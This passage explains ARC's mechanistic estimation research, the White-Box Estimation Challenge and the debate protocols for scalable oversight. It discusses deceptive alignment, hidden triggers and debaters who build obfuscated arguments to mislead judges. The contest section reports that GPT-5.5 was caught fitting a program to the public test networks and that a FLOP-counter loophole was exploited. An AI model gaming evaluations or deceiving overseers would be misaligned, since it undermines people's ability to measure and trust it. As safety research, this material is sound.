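To see why ARC believes the principle, suppose that for a circuit with 100 input bits, the presumption of independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference, which is far too large to be chance over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. So there should be some structure that explains it. One of the two kinds ARC considers is gates that share inputs, as in the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where assuming independence gives 1/16 instead of the correct 1/8. If π describes the sharing, G can correct its estimate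 without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for just 49% of their 1,024 settings. There is no reason for the 49%, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. G then uses its time to run the circuit on all 1,024 settings.

This second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling, since no explanation can replace checking outputs that are effectively random. If we model the 1,024 outputs as coin flips and G counts every unchecked setting as one half, the expected squared error after ten runs is about 0.025 for sampling and 0.0002 for G. After 512 runs it is about 0.0005 for sampling and 0.0001 for G, so G is still better, but not dramatically.

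### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a working rule instead of a definition. Winer, writing for ARC, says the rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 known outputs are 1 and there is still no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. For n = 100 this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

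If the network does always output 1, that estimate is about as wrong as it can be. ARC accepts this because it believes a short explanation would then exist, and G may return 1 once it receives that explanation. The strictness is meant to guard against deceptive alignment.

Winer's example comes from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. To estimate the average by sampling, we divide 40 by 1,000 and get 0.04. In the mechanistic method, we presume that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so we estimate that the unchecked numbers add zero to the sum.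 We then divide the same 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004.

If those presumptions are right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate than sampling. If they are wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians have proved that the values balance out in the long run, but not that they are uncorrelated. ARC claims that if the values are correlated, there is an argument showing this, which G could receive as advice.

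The 1,000 numbers may be chosen at random without breaking the rule, as long as nobody then assumes that the rest are similar. A ban on random sampling is therefore only a rough description of what ARC means.

Winer applies the rule to the parts of a model as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a calculated description of an earlier layer rather than from real inputs. By that standard, ARC's calculation with the three conditions isn't fully mechanistic, because it samples each condition. A fully mechanistic estimate would have to derive each one-in-a-million figure from how the network works.

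Real data need an exception because somebody has to measure, for example, how often people ask for homework help; nobody can deduce it from a model's weights. Winer allows this because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature to do so (data poisoning aside).

Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0, and the model fails on inputs above 3. The failure rate is then 0.135%. With 100 samples, counting failures gives an estimate of zero 87% of the time. But the same samples can be used to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and calculating the failure rate from that estimate gives roughly 0.10% to 0.19%. This second method uses the samples only to learn about the inputs and works out the model's behaviour by deduction.

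According to Hilton, ARC now finds very few edge cases and can usually say with some confidence whether a method counts. He concedes that others cannot yet check this. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's work, explains the word as "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests judging borderline methods by whether they help with ARC's later goals. That may be enough to guide research within ARC, but outsiders who want to test the principle would have to ask ARC what counts.

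### Can the word be dropped or replaced?

Without the word, the principle is trivially true. G can ignore π and run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, which is sampling itself.

Replacing "mechanistic" with "deterministic" doesn't help much, because G can still sample at fixed inputs, as a heuristic estimator could. Random lists of inputs meet the error limit on average, so at least one list meets it, and π could specify that list. Writing out millions of inputs would make π too long, but a standard generator turns a seed of 2n bits into a list that works just as well. One seed for each doubling of the list's length is enough, which takes about 2n² bits in total, comparable to one n × n layer of weights.

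A ban on running the network would be too strict, because G needs to check the 1,024 settings in the circuit example. Requiring G to do much better than sampling would also fail there, because the outputs for half of the settings can't be deduced from the outputs for the other half.

The word matters most for rare failures, because an estimate of zero can then meet the error limit. If a network fails with probability p, an estimate of zero has a squared error of p². The limit is ε²p(1 − p), so zero is acceptable whenever p is below roughly ε². With a budget of a million runs, G could return zero for every failure rate below about one in a million. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampling does worse than a guess of zero once p falls below one over the number of samples.

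So even a proof of the principle would not show that anyone can estimate the failure rates ARC cares about. ARC hopes that an estimator that works from structure and matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much of it. This is plausible, and the three conditions illustrate it, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

Researchers can avoid the word by naming a particular algorithm. A claim that this algorithm reaches a given accuracy in a given time is fully formal. The average-case version of the principle produces many such claims. It requires G to match sampling only on average over random instances of an architecture, which have little structure to point out, so π can be empty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats several such problems as particular choices of M. ARC has solved some of them, including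 wide networks with random weights, but each solution covers only its own architecture.

ARC has tried other wordings that keep the undefined word. One removes ε, gives G only about as much time as a single run of the network, and allows a squared error as large as the variance of one run. This version is almost equivalent to the original principle because M can be any architecture, including one that runs another network m times and averages the results. The average has m times less variance than a single run of that other network, so G has to be as accurate as m samples. The same argument covers more efficient methods such as importance sampling, because M can carry out the method itself. The equivalence is not exact because the original principle needs one G that works for every m.

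Another version takes M to be a universal machine, which treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. An estimator that works for this architecture would work for all the others, since any network can be written as a program. If the program is random and G gets no advice, G has to find the structure itself, and its estimates must still converge to the right answer as it gets more time, which ARC calls arguably bold.

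In the boldest form of the principle, Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method with access to the training or selection process that produced the parameters can match or beat any estimation procedure. They argue that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies, instead of having them play.

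### Explanations that somebody can find

The version with random contexts guarantees only that a suitable π exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which for every M there exists a G such that for every training algorithm T there exists an explaining algorithm E such that for every ε > 0 the same three requirements hold. T turns a random seed s into parameters θ, and E turns the same seed into an explanation π in at most a constant times T's running time. The error limit now applies on average over both c and s.

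The seed fixes the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training, so E can rerun the training and build π along the way. If E takes exactly as long as T, the developers pay twice as much as they would for training alone, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can find the worst θ and E can find the most helpful π.

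G doesn't have to check that π is true. Suppose T tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one, θ, whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. E can observe this search and record in π that θ is an unlucky choice, but this may have no short proof, so G has to use the claim without one.

The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture had to reject almost every random circuit, whatever the advice, but the matching sampling principle has no such safeguard. ARC thinks it doesn't need one, because the train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy on average over training. If G had to verify its advice, ARC would allow it |θ| times as much time, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical for a real network.

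Trusting π makes it harder to distinguish explaining an answer from supplying it. ARC holds that π may include information about luck produced by a selection process, but not about luck that arose by accident.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

A program that reads only the finished weights probably can't replace E in general, because of obfuscation. For example, a small program that outputs 1 on every input for an obvious reason can be scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation. Sampling still gives the right answer immediately. A mechanistic estimator needs the reason, and there may be no efficient program that can recover it from the scrambled code.

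As with the scrambled circuit of NOT gates, π can still record the original program and how it was scrambled, so obfuscation doesn't refute the version that requires only that π exist. Obfuscation defeats E only if E starts after training, because an E that observes the scrambling can save the original program before it disappears.

Ordinary training may never produce structure this well hidden, but Wu and colleagues also expect that estimators for trained or adversarially chosen networks will need access to the process that produced those networks.

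ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are the base case, because every network starts out that way. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each small change to the weights. Winer describes the aim as adding every fact the model learns to the advice. For example, if the model learns that some chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the estimated risk of catastrophe should reflect that even if no human knows it. He thinks it is very loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by construction.

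ARC doesn't know what form the advice should take. One proposal is to compress θ, so that π is a shorter program that quickly reconstructs it. The hope is that anything that can't be compressed further behaves like a random instance, so a method for random instances would work on π. But ARC has since written that this doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose the network applies a one-way function to its own weights and then behaves according to the result. The result may be highly structured even though the weights look random, and a short description of the result wouldn't let anyone reconstruct the weights efficiently. In that case, π would be a compression of the result instead of the weights.

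Winer calls much of this thinking half-baked, because ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to convey structure. He writes that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

### Christiano's two bets

In August 2026 Christiano, who had returned to ARC as executive director, said its plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. This corresponds to the version with random contexts, where π only has to exist. The second, which he considers much riskier, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. This corresponds to the train-and-explain version, where training finds the phenomenon and E may take at most a constant multiple of the training time.

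His evidence for both comes from the history of mathematics and physics. When a computational experiment gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls that prefer one side of the table, people have nearly always come to understand it well enough to predict it. This supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians found and explained those phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds far more complex phenomena in neural networks, and nobody has shown that it can also find the explanations.

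The formal versions are stronger claims than the bets. If some networks needed explanations as long as the square of their size, the version with random contexts would be false, but every phenomenon might still have an explanation. The train-and-explain version also covers every possible training algorithm, so a contrived algorithm that no developer would use might refute it. Christiano's second bet could still be right about the networks that developers actually train.

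## What has been proved and measured for the matching sampling principle

ARC works on the matching sampling principle one kind of problem at a time, starting with problems whose parameters are all random. These problems need no explanation π.

### Random half-spaces

A vector v divides space into two halves, the points x with v · x ≥ 0 and the rest. The Alignment Research Center took k random unit vectors in n dimensions and asked how likely a random direction x is to satisfy v · x ≥ 0 for all of them. Treating the k conditions as independent gives 2⁻ᵏ, but the true probability depends on the directions of the vectors drawn. Checking one random direction takes about kn steps, so an estimator meant to match 1/ε² samples is allowed about kn/ε² steps.

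ARC's algorithm works through the vectors one at a time. It keeps a polynomial in the coordinates of x that approximates a function equal to 1 if x meets every condition so far and 0 otherwise. The polynomial starts as the constant 1. For each new vector, the algorithm multiplies the polynomial by the new condition, then replaces the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average squared difference from it. After the last vector, it returns the exact average of the polynomial.

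Take two vectors and d = 1. Only the direction of x matters, so we can let its coordinates be independent standard normal variables. The closest linear function to the first condition is then 1/2 + (v₁ · x)/√(2π). Multiplying this by the second condition and averaging gives

1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ = v₁ · v₂.

The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have |ρ| of about 0.1. For ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the exact value is 0.26594. Sampling would need about 275 million directions to be that accurate. With many vectors there is no simple exact formula, and the algorithm has to limit the errors from all the approximation steps.

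ARC sets d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². For n = 100 and a budget of 10,000 samples, d is 2. A quadratic polynomial in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, so the algorithm stores roughly as many numbers as there are samples in the budget. Calculating each approximation fast enough was the hard part. ARC did this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when the inputs are normally distributed.

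The function in this problem is a product of k simple random functions, and the method extends to other products whose factors are random in a sufficiently symmetric way. One example is the share of true-or-false settings that satisfy a random logical formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the kind with brackets joined by "and". Each bracket is a function that equals 1 or 0, and the formula is their product. Another example is the permanent of a matrix of random 1s and −1s. The permanent is like the determinant, except that all its terms have plus signs. It is also an average of products, since

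per(A) = E[x₁x₂…xₙ × (row 1 of A · x) × … × (row n of A · x)],

where each xᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, the four choices of signs give 4, 0, 0 and 4, and their average is 2, the permanent. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center presented its approach as a fairly general method for problems of this type.

Without the symmetry, ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a normal distribution with arbitrary covariances or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

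### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues solved a harder case, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a network. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate its average output over standard normal inputs.

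Most theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights. That average is zero here, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive. But each network has its own average output over inputs, which the algorithm can estimate only from the weights.

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which carries means, covariances and higher-order relationships from layer to layer. The plain form isn't accurate enough because it cuts short a series in powers of the covariance. At width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√256, or 1/16, so the later terms are soon negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping the later terms leaves an error that extra width never removes. Wu and colleagues separately calculate the terms in which a neuron appears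 more than once, and they track one additional number when the highest order K is odd. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

They prove the following for networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden layers, as the width n grows:

- For any tolerance ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, the algorithm has a mean squared error of O(ε²) on average over the random weights and runs in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
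- If ε² is also at most a constant times 1/n², a version of the algorithm runs in time O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

The condition on ε is there because carrying a full table of covariances through one layer takes about n³ steps, and n/ε² reaches n³ only when ε² is 1/n² or smaller. For n = 256 and ε² = 1/n², sampling needs about 65,000 runs, each with about 65,000 multiplications per layer. That makes 4.3 billion multiplications per layer, compared with 17 million for n³. The real saving is smaller because the O notation hides constants that grow with depth.

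The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because they used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe it can be extended. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps, and determined the true averages by running about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of their algorithm had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, the advantage was roughly 10 to 100 times, and in some cases the algorithm reached the same error with less than one hundredth of the FLOPs. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement to sampling that spreads the inputs out evenly, helped by a factor of 10 at most.

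To test rare events, they replaced the last activation function with a detector that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The third-order version of their algorithm took about as many FLOPs as running 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or about 2 in a million. Sampling would need about 6 million inputs to match that. The algorithm kept beating every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

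This is the best evidence so far that reading the weights can reveal failures that tests would miss. But the rare event here is an unusually large value of a roughly normally distributed quantity, and the algorithm starts from a normal approximation. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour need not produce a slightly heavier tail.

ARC eventually wants to train networks on such estimates, so that a model learns to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. In a small test of this idea, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by following the gradient of the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only while the weights are random.

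The method also gets worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. At width 256, going from 4 to 32 hidden layers would multiply this bound by 512 when K = 3. Sampling's relative error depends only on the number of samples. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or for a network of fixed width as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

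Counting FLOPs also somewhat overstates the algorithm's performance. The algorithm is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because a small share of its operations takes up most of the time. ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code, so this limit may be easier to remove than the others.

### A public contest at greater depth

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on these results. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron. The score is the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, with a floor on that share so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little compute. Contestants may use any method, including sampling.

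AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes the first prize round, which uses networks of width 256 and depth 32 and sets a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network. Running one input through such a network takes about 4.2 million FLOPs, so the budget covers about 65,000 samples.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, though the results are provisional. The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026. When it opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on private networks, and no final standings for either phase seem to have appeared.

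These figures are unofficial. They come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), in which a participant summarised more than 60 forum topics with the help of a language model. Plain sampling had a mean squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the public test networks. Several teams reached about 2 × 10⁻⁷ by running each network on some 66,000 carefully spaced inputs. Team Puffi cut the error of the third-order version of ARC's own algorithm by 77%, but the remaining error was about 27 × 10⁻⁷, four times that of plain sampling. The top entry on the public board had an error of 0.36 × 10⁻⁷, and its author had not published the method.

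A further experiment by jamesrahenry helps to explain the gap. It compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling using equal computation, which is about 512 samples at width 256. At depth 32 the two had about the same error. Sampling matched the analytic method at a depth below 24 for networks of width 64, and at a depth of at least 48 for width 1,024. But the contest budget allows 65,000 samples. Each doubling of the samples halves the squared error, whereas an analytic method can use more computation only by tracking higher-order terms, which take far more computation and can make the estimates worse for deep networks. So the mechanistic methods seem to lose mainly because they can't yet use more computation to improve accuracy at this depth.

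Existing cumulant methods may have room for improvement. Another participant calculated that a method given the exact means and covariances at every layer would have come about fifth on the public board. That is much better than existing cumulant methods, but it suggests that better estimates of means and covariances alone would not be enough to win.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a successful entry that runs the same fixed set of inputs through every network. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference, but under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule it counts as sampling, not as a mechanistic method. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards a separate prize at its own discretion and is most interested in mechanistic methods.

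Some contestants found shortcuts to a good score. A final rescore removed two entries from the top of the leaderboard because their errors were lower than any published technique could explain. One participant disclosed that the FLOP counter did not count some additions, which roughly doubled the number of samples that fit within the budget. Another caught GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, fitting a program to the public test networks. For the second round, AIcrowd banned all computation that its counter did not track.

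This means that the guarantee for large widths gives little indication of how wide a network has to be in practice, but it doesn't refute the principle. ARC's version for random networks requires an estimator that works for a given architecture, and nobody has shown that such an estimator is impossible for depth 32 and width 256.

### Networks that have been trained

The solved cases support the idea that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when nothing has selected the parameters. They don't test whether a short explanation can capture the structure that training creates, which is the part of the principle that matters for safety.

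ARC's first serious attempt at that part concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights W into the hidden layer are random, and training chooses only the weights v from the hidden layer to the single output. In the principle's terms, W is the random context and v is θ. The estimator must match sampling on average over W for every possible v.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because training could make the high-order terms matter most. Suppose v makes the output neuron's input f equal to x₁x₂x₃, where the x's are independent standard normal inputs. Then f has mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, like a standard normal variable. But the average of f⁴ is 27, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable. If the output neuron raised its input to the fourth power, a method that stops at the third order would therefore underestimate the average output by a factor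 of nine.

ARC instead plans to approximate f by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs and put its coefficients in π. π can hold all the coefficients the estimator needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC believes a program could learn these coefficients alongside v during ordinary training. The estimator then has to calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f from the coefficients, and each of these quantities is an infinite sum. Calculating the sums by brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are merely large, ARC reported in 2025 that it had made substantial progress but had no complete solution.

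Even a full solution would cover a narrow case, since only one layer is trained and the inputs are normally distributed. It would still be the first solution to a problem in which the estimator needs the information in π.

ARC has also studied very small trained networks, which, unlike the wide random ones, contain an algorithm learned in training. One task was to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The right answer and the distribution of inputs are both defined exactly, so a network's accuracy is a purely mathematical quantity. Researchers can try to deduce it from the weights and then check the result by sampling.

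### Can everything be explained?

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. He explains his reasons in a series of posts that ARC links to from its blog. He says his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts it at about zero.

He doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size, made of 1s and −1s, in which every two rows are perpendicular. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such matrices of size 100 is about e^(−5,600), yet they exist. Mathematicians know how to construct one of that size, and the construction explains why they exist. They have neither a proof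 nor a simple heuristic argument for the general claim, though most of them expect it to be true. ARC therefore has to say that either the conjecture is false or people have overlooked an explanation.

Matolcsi's greater worry concerns facts about the world. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, and no study of the weights will reveal that reason. An explanation of the model has to include this pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to", which would make it useless against deceptive alignment. He saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

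He also did not see how to choose what a search for explanations should work on. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the reasons for the model's good behaviour. Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar difficulty. "The system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture on the screen equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

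Hilton largely agreed that the plan is daunting. He thought the best reason to do the research was to reach an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected that such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the particular plans fail. When Matolcsi pressed him, Hilton conceded that any realistic use in alignment has to address the question of empirical regularities. He thought this question would be easier to state once there was a working notion of explanation.

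In 2026, Christiano gave a bolder answer, that in a purely computational setting everything has to be explained, including how much less often a chess-playing network wins after losing its queen. ARC now holds this view, though it had once expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. It now accepts unexplained facts only about real data, and prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact of this kind. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would adopt it as a fact about the data.

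He also thinks the problem of what to explain has mostly gone away. The explanation π now describes the model's overall structure rather than a particular behaviour, and the estimator handles the remaining unstructured details by taking more time on each question. On goals, he agrees that if an AI system builds another, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new system is aligned.

This answer is easier to test than the position Matolcsi criticised, because a failure in a purely computational setting could no longer be blamed on brute facts. But it depends on a kind of explanation that nobody has yet produced for a trained network, and Christiano says the treatment of real data has received less attention than the rest. Matolcsi says he is no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. He had already said that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a single method that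 explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would change his mind. Those tasks involve no unknown data, and Christiano says ARC should be able to explain everything in such cases.

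## Debate between AI systems as a claim in complexity theory

ARC's methods need access to a network's weights, whereas debate uses only what the systems produce. Like ELK, debate addresses the problem that people can't reliably check the work of systems more capable than they are. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. At the end, the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. For example, one system, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks.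 The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't have to compare every destination.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about people and AI systems, but they also prove a theorem about an idealised version.

### The theorem and one debate tree

In the idealised version, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If only Alice speaks, H can confirm any answer that has a short proof, which gives the class NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when there exists a statement x such that for every reply y, H accepts. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm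 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is:

For every problem L in PSPACE there exists a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, solves L.

The proof takes two lines because a textbook theorem already expresses every PSPACE problem as an alternation of "there exists" and "for all". The new idea was to interpret that alternation as an argument between two AI systems.

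One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice must split that range the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
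| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The full tree has 16 leaves, but the judge checks only one. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, but a debate takes only 1,000 rounds. If Alice had answered six and stayed honest, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

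*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, for every problem debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits of the debate proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

Bob, the honest debater, has the harder job because he must know the true count in each half to pick the false one. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000 bits. No real debater could do this computation, and the theorem does not cover debaters who can't. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

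Another gap comes from the order of the quantifiers. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but developers can't design human judges and can only give them instructions.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that a particular 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. The test that exposed 561 quickly shows Bob that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains an actual factor. If Bob could always tell which range to dispute, he could keep halving it and find a factor in about a thousand rounds, but nobody knows how to factor such numbers efficiently. If he guesses every time, his chance of reaching a factor is about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

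This is an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know to be wrong although neither can locate the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, set out the problem in 2020. They don't think the factoring example would defeat debate by itself, because Bob might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking an ordinary proof. They also give a more general recipe. Let F be a false claim. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims:

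- A is true.
- A implies F.

Together these prove F, and exactly one of them is false. She can defend each by splitting it again in a similar way with a new statement. After 20 rounds, F depends on about a million claims, exactly one of which is false.

A judge who checks a few of these claims will find them all correct. The judge would see the same thing if Alice had an honest proof with a million steps and a dishonest Bob insisted that it contained an error somewhere.

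Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people about physics questions. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the questions would be too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the two sides' largest disagreement about any final step was roughly 100% versus 96%. Small differences like this matter because 30 independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right are only 29% likely to all be right.

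Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. The debaters must then be able to write out the whole argument, so we can no longer hope for debate to cover PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they can't spell out for a layperson, such as an intuition built on many past cases.

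### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the statement so that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. The task is to carry out a procedure M with T steps, some of which consult the oracle.

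Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob carries out the procedure himself, compares the results and names the first step where Alice went wrong. The judge checks only that step. If L is a problem that M decides in T steps, with oracle questions of length l, then there is a debate in which:

- the honest debater needs O(T log T) steps;
- the judge needs O(l log T) steps;
- the number of questions put to people is a constant that doesn't depend on T.

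The judge asks separate copies of the debaters about single entries instead of reading the whole record. These copies can't see the rest of the debate, so Alice can't change her record to suit Bob's objection.

This avoids obfuscation because Alice must write out everything, and each step is simple enough to check. But it also limits the theorem to arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. The 2025 follow-up points out that, for a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem also gives both debaters access to the oracle, so they must predict human judgements exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

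Human judgement also varies from person to person and day to day, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. The theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ. A procedure that needs 1,000 separate "yes" answers has a large K. If each answer drops from certain to 99.9% likely, the chance of getting all 1,000 falls to 37%.

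The number of human judgements is then proportional to K² and still independent of T, but the constant is very large. In the published protocol, people answer the disputed question 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. Even for K = 1, this is about 20 million answers. A more careful proof could presumably reduce the number, but the current theorem shows only how the number of judgements grows, not that collecting them is practical.

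Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this second theorem, with slightly different constants, in the proof assistant Lean. This is good reason to trust the deduction, but Lean cannot check whether people behave like the oracle.

### Estimates instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments too long to write out. Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute. The protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

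1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the last one.

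In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. The last round compares his estimate with the human judgement.

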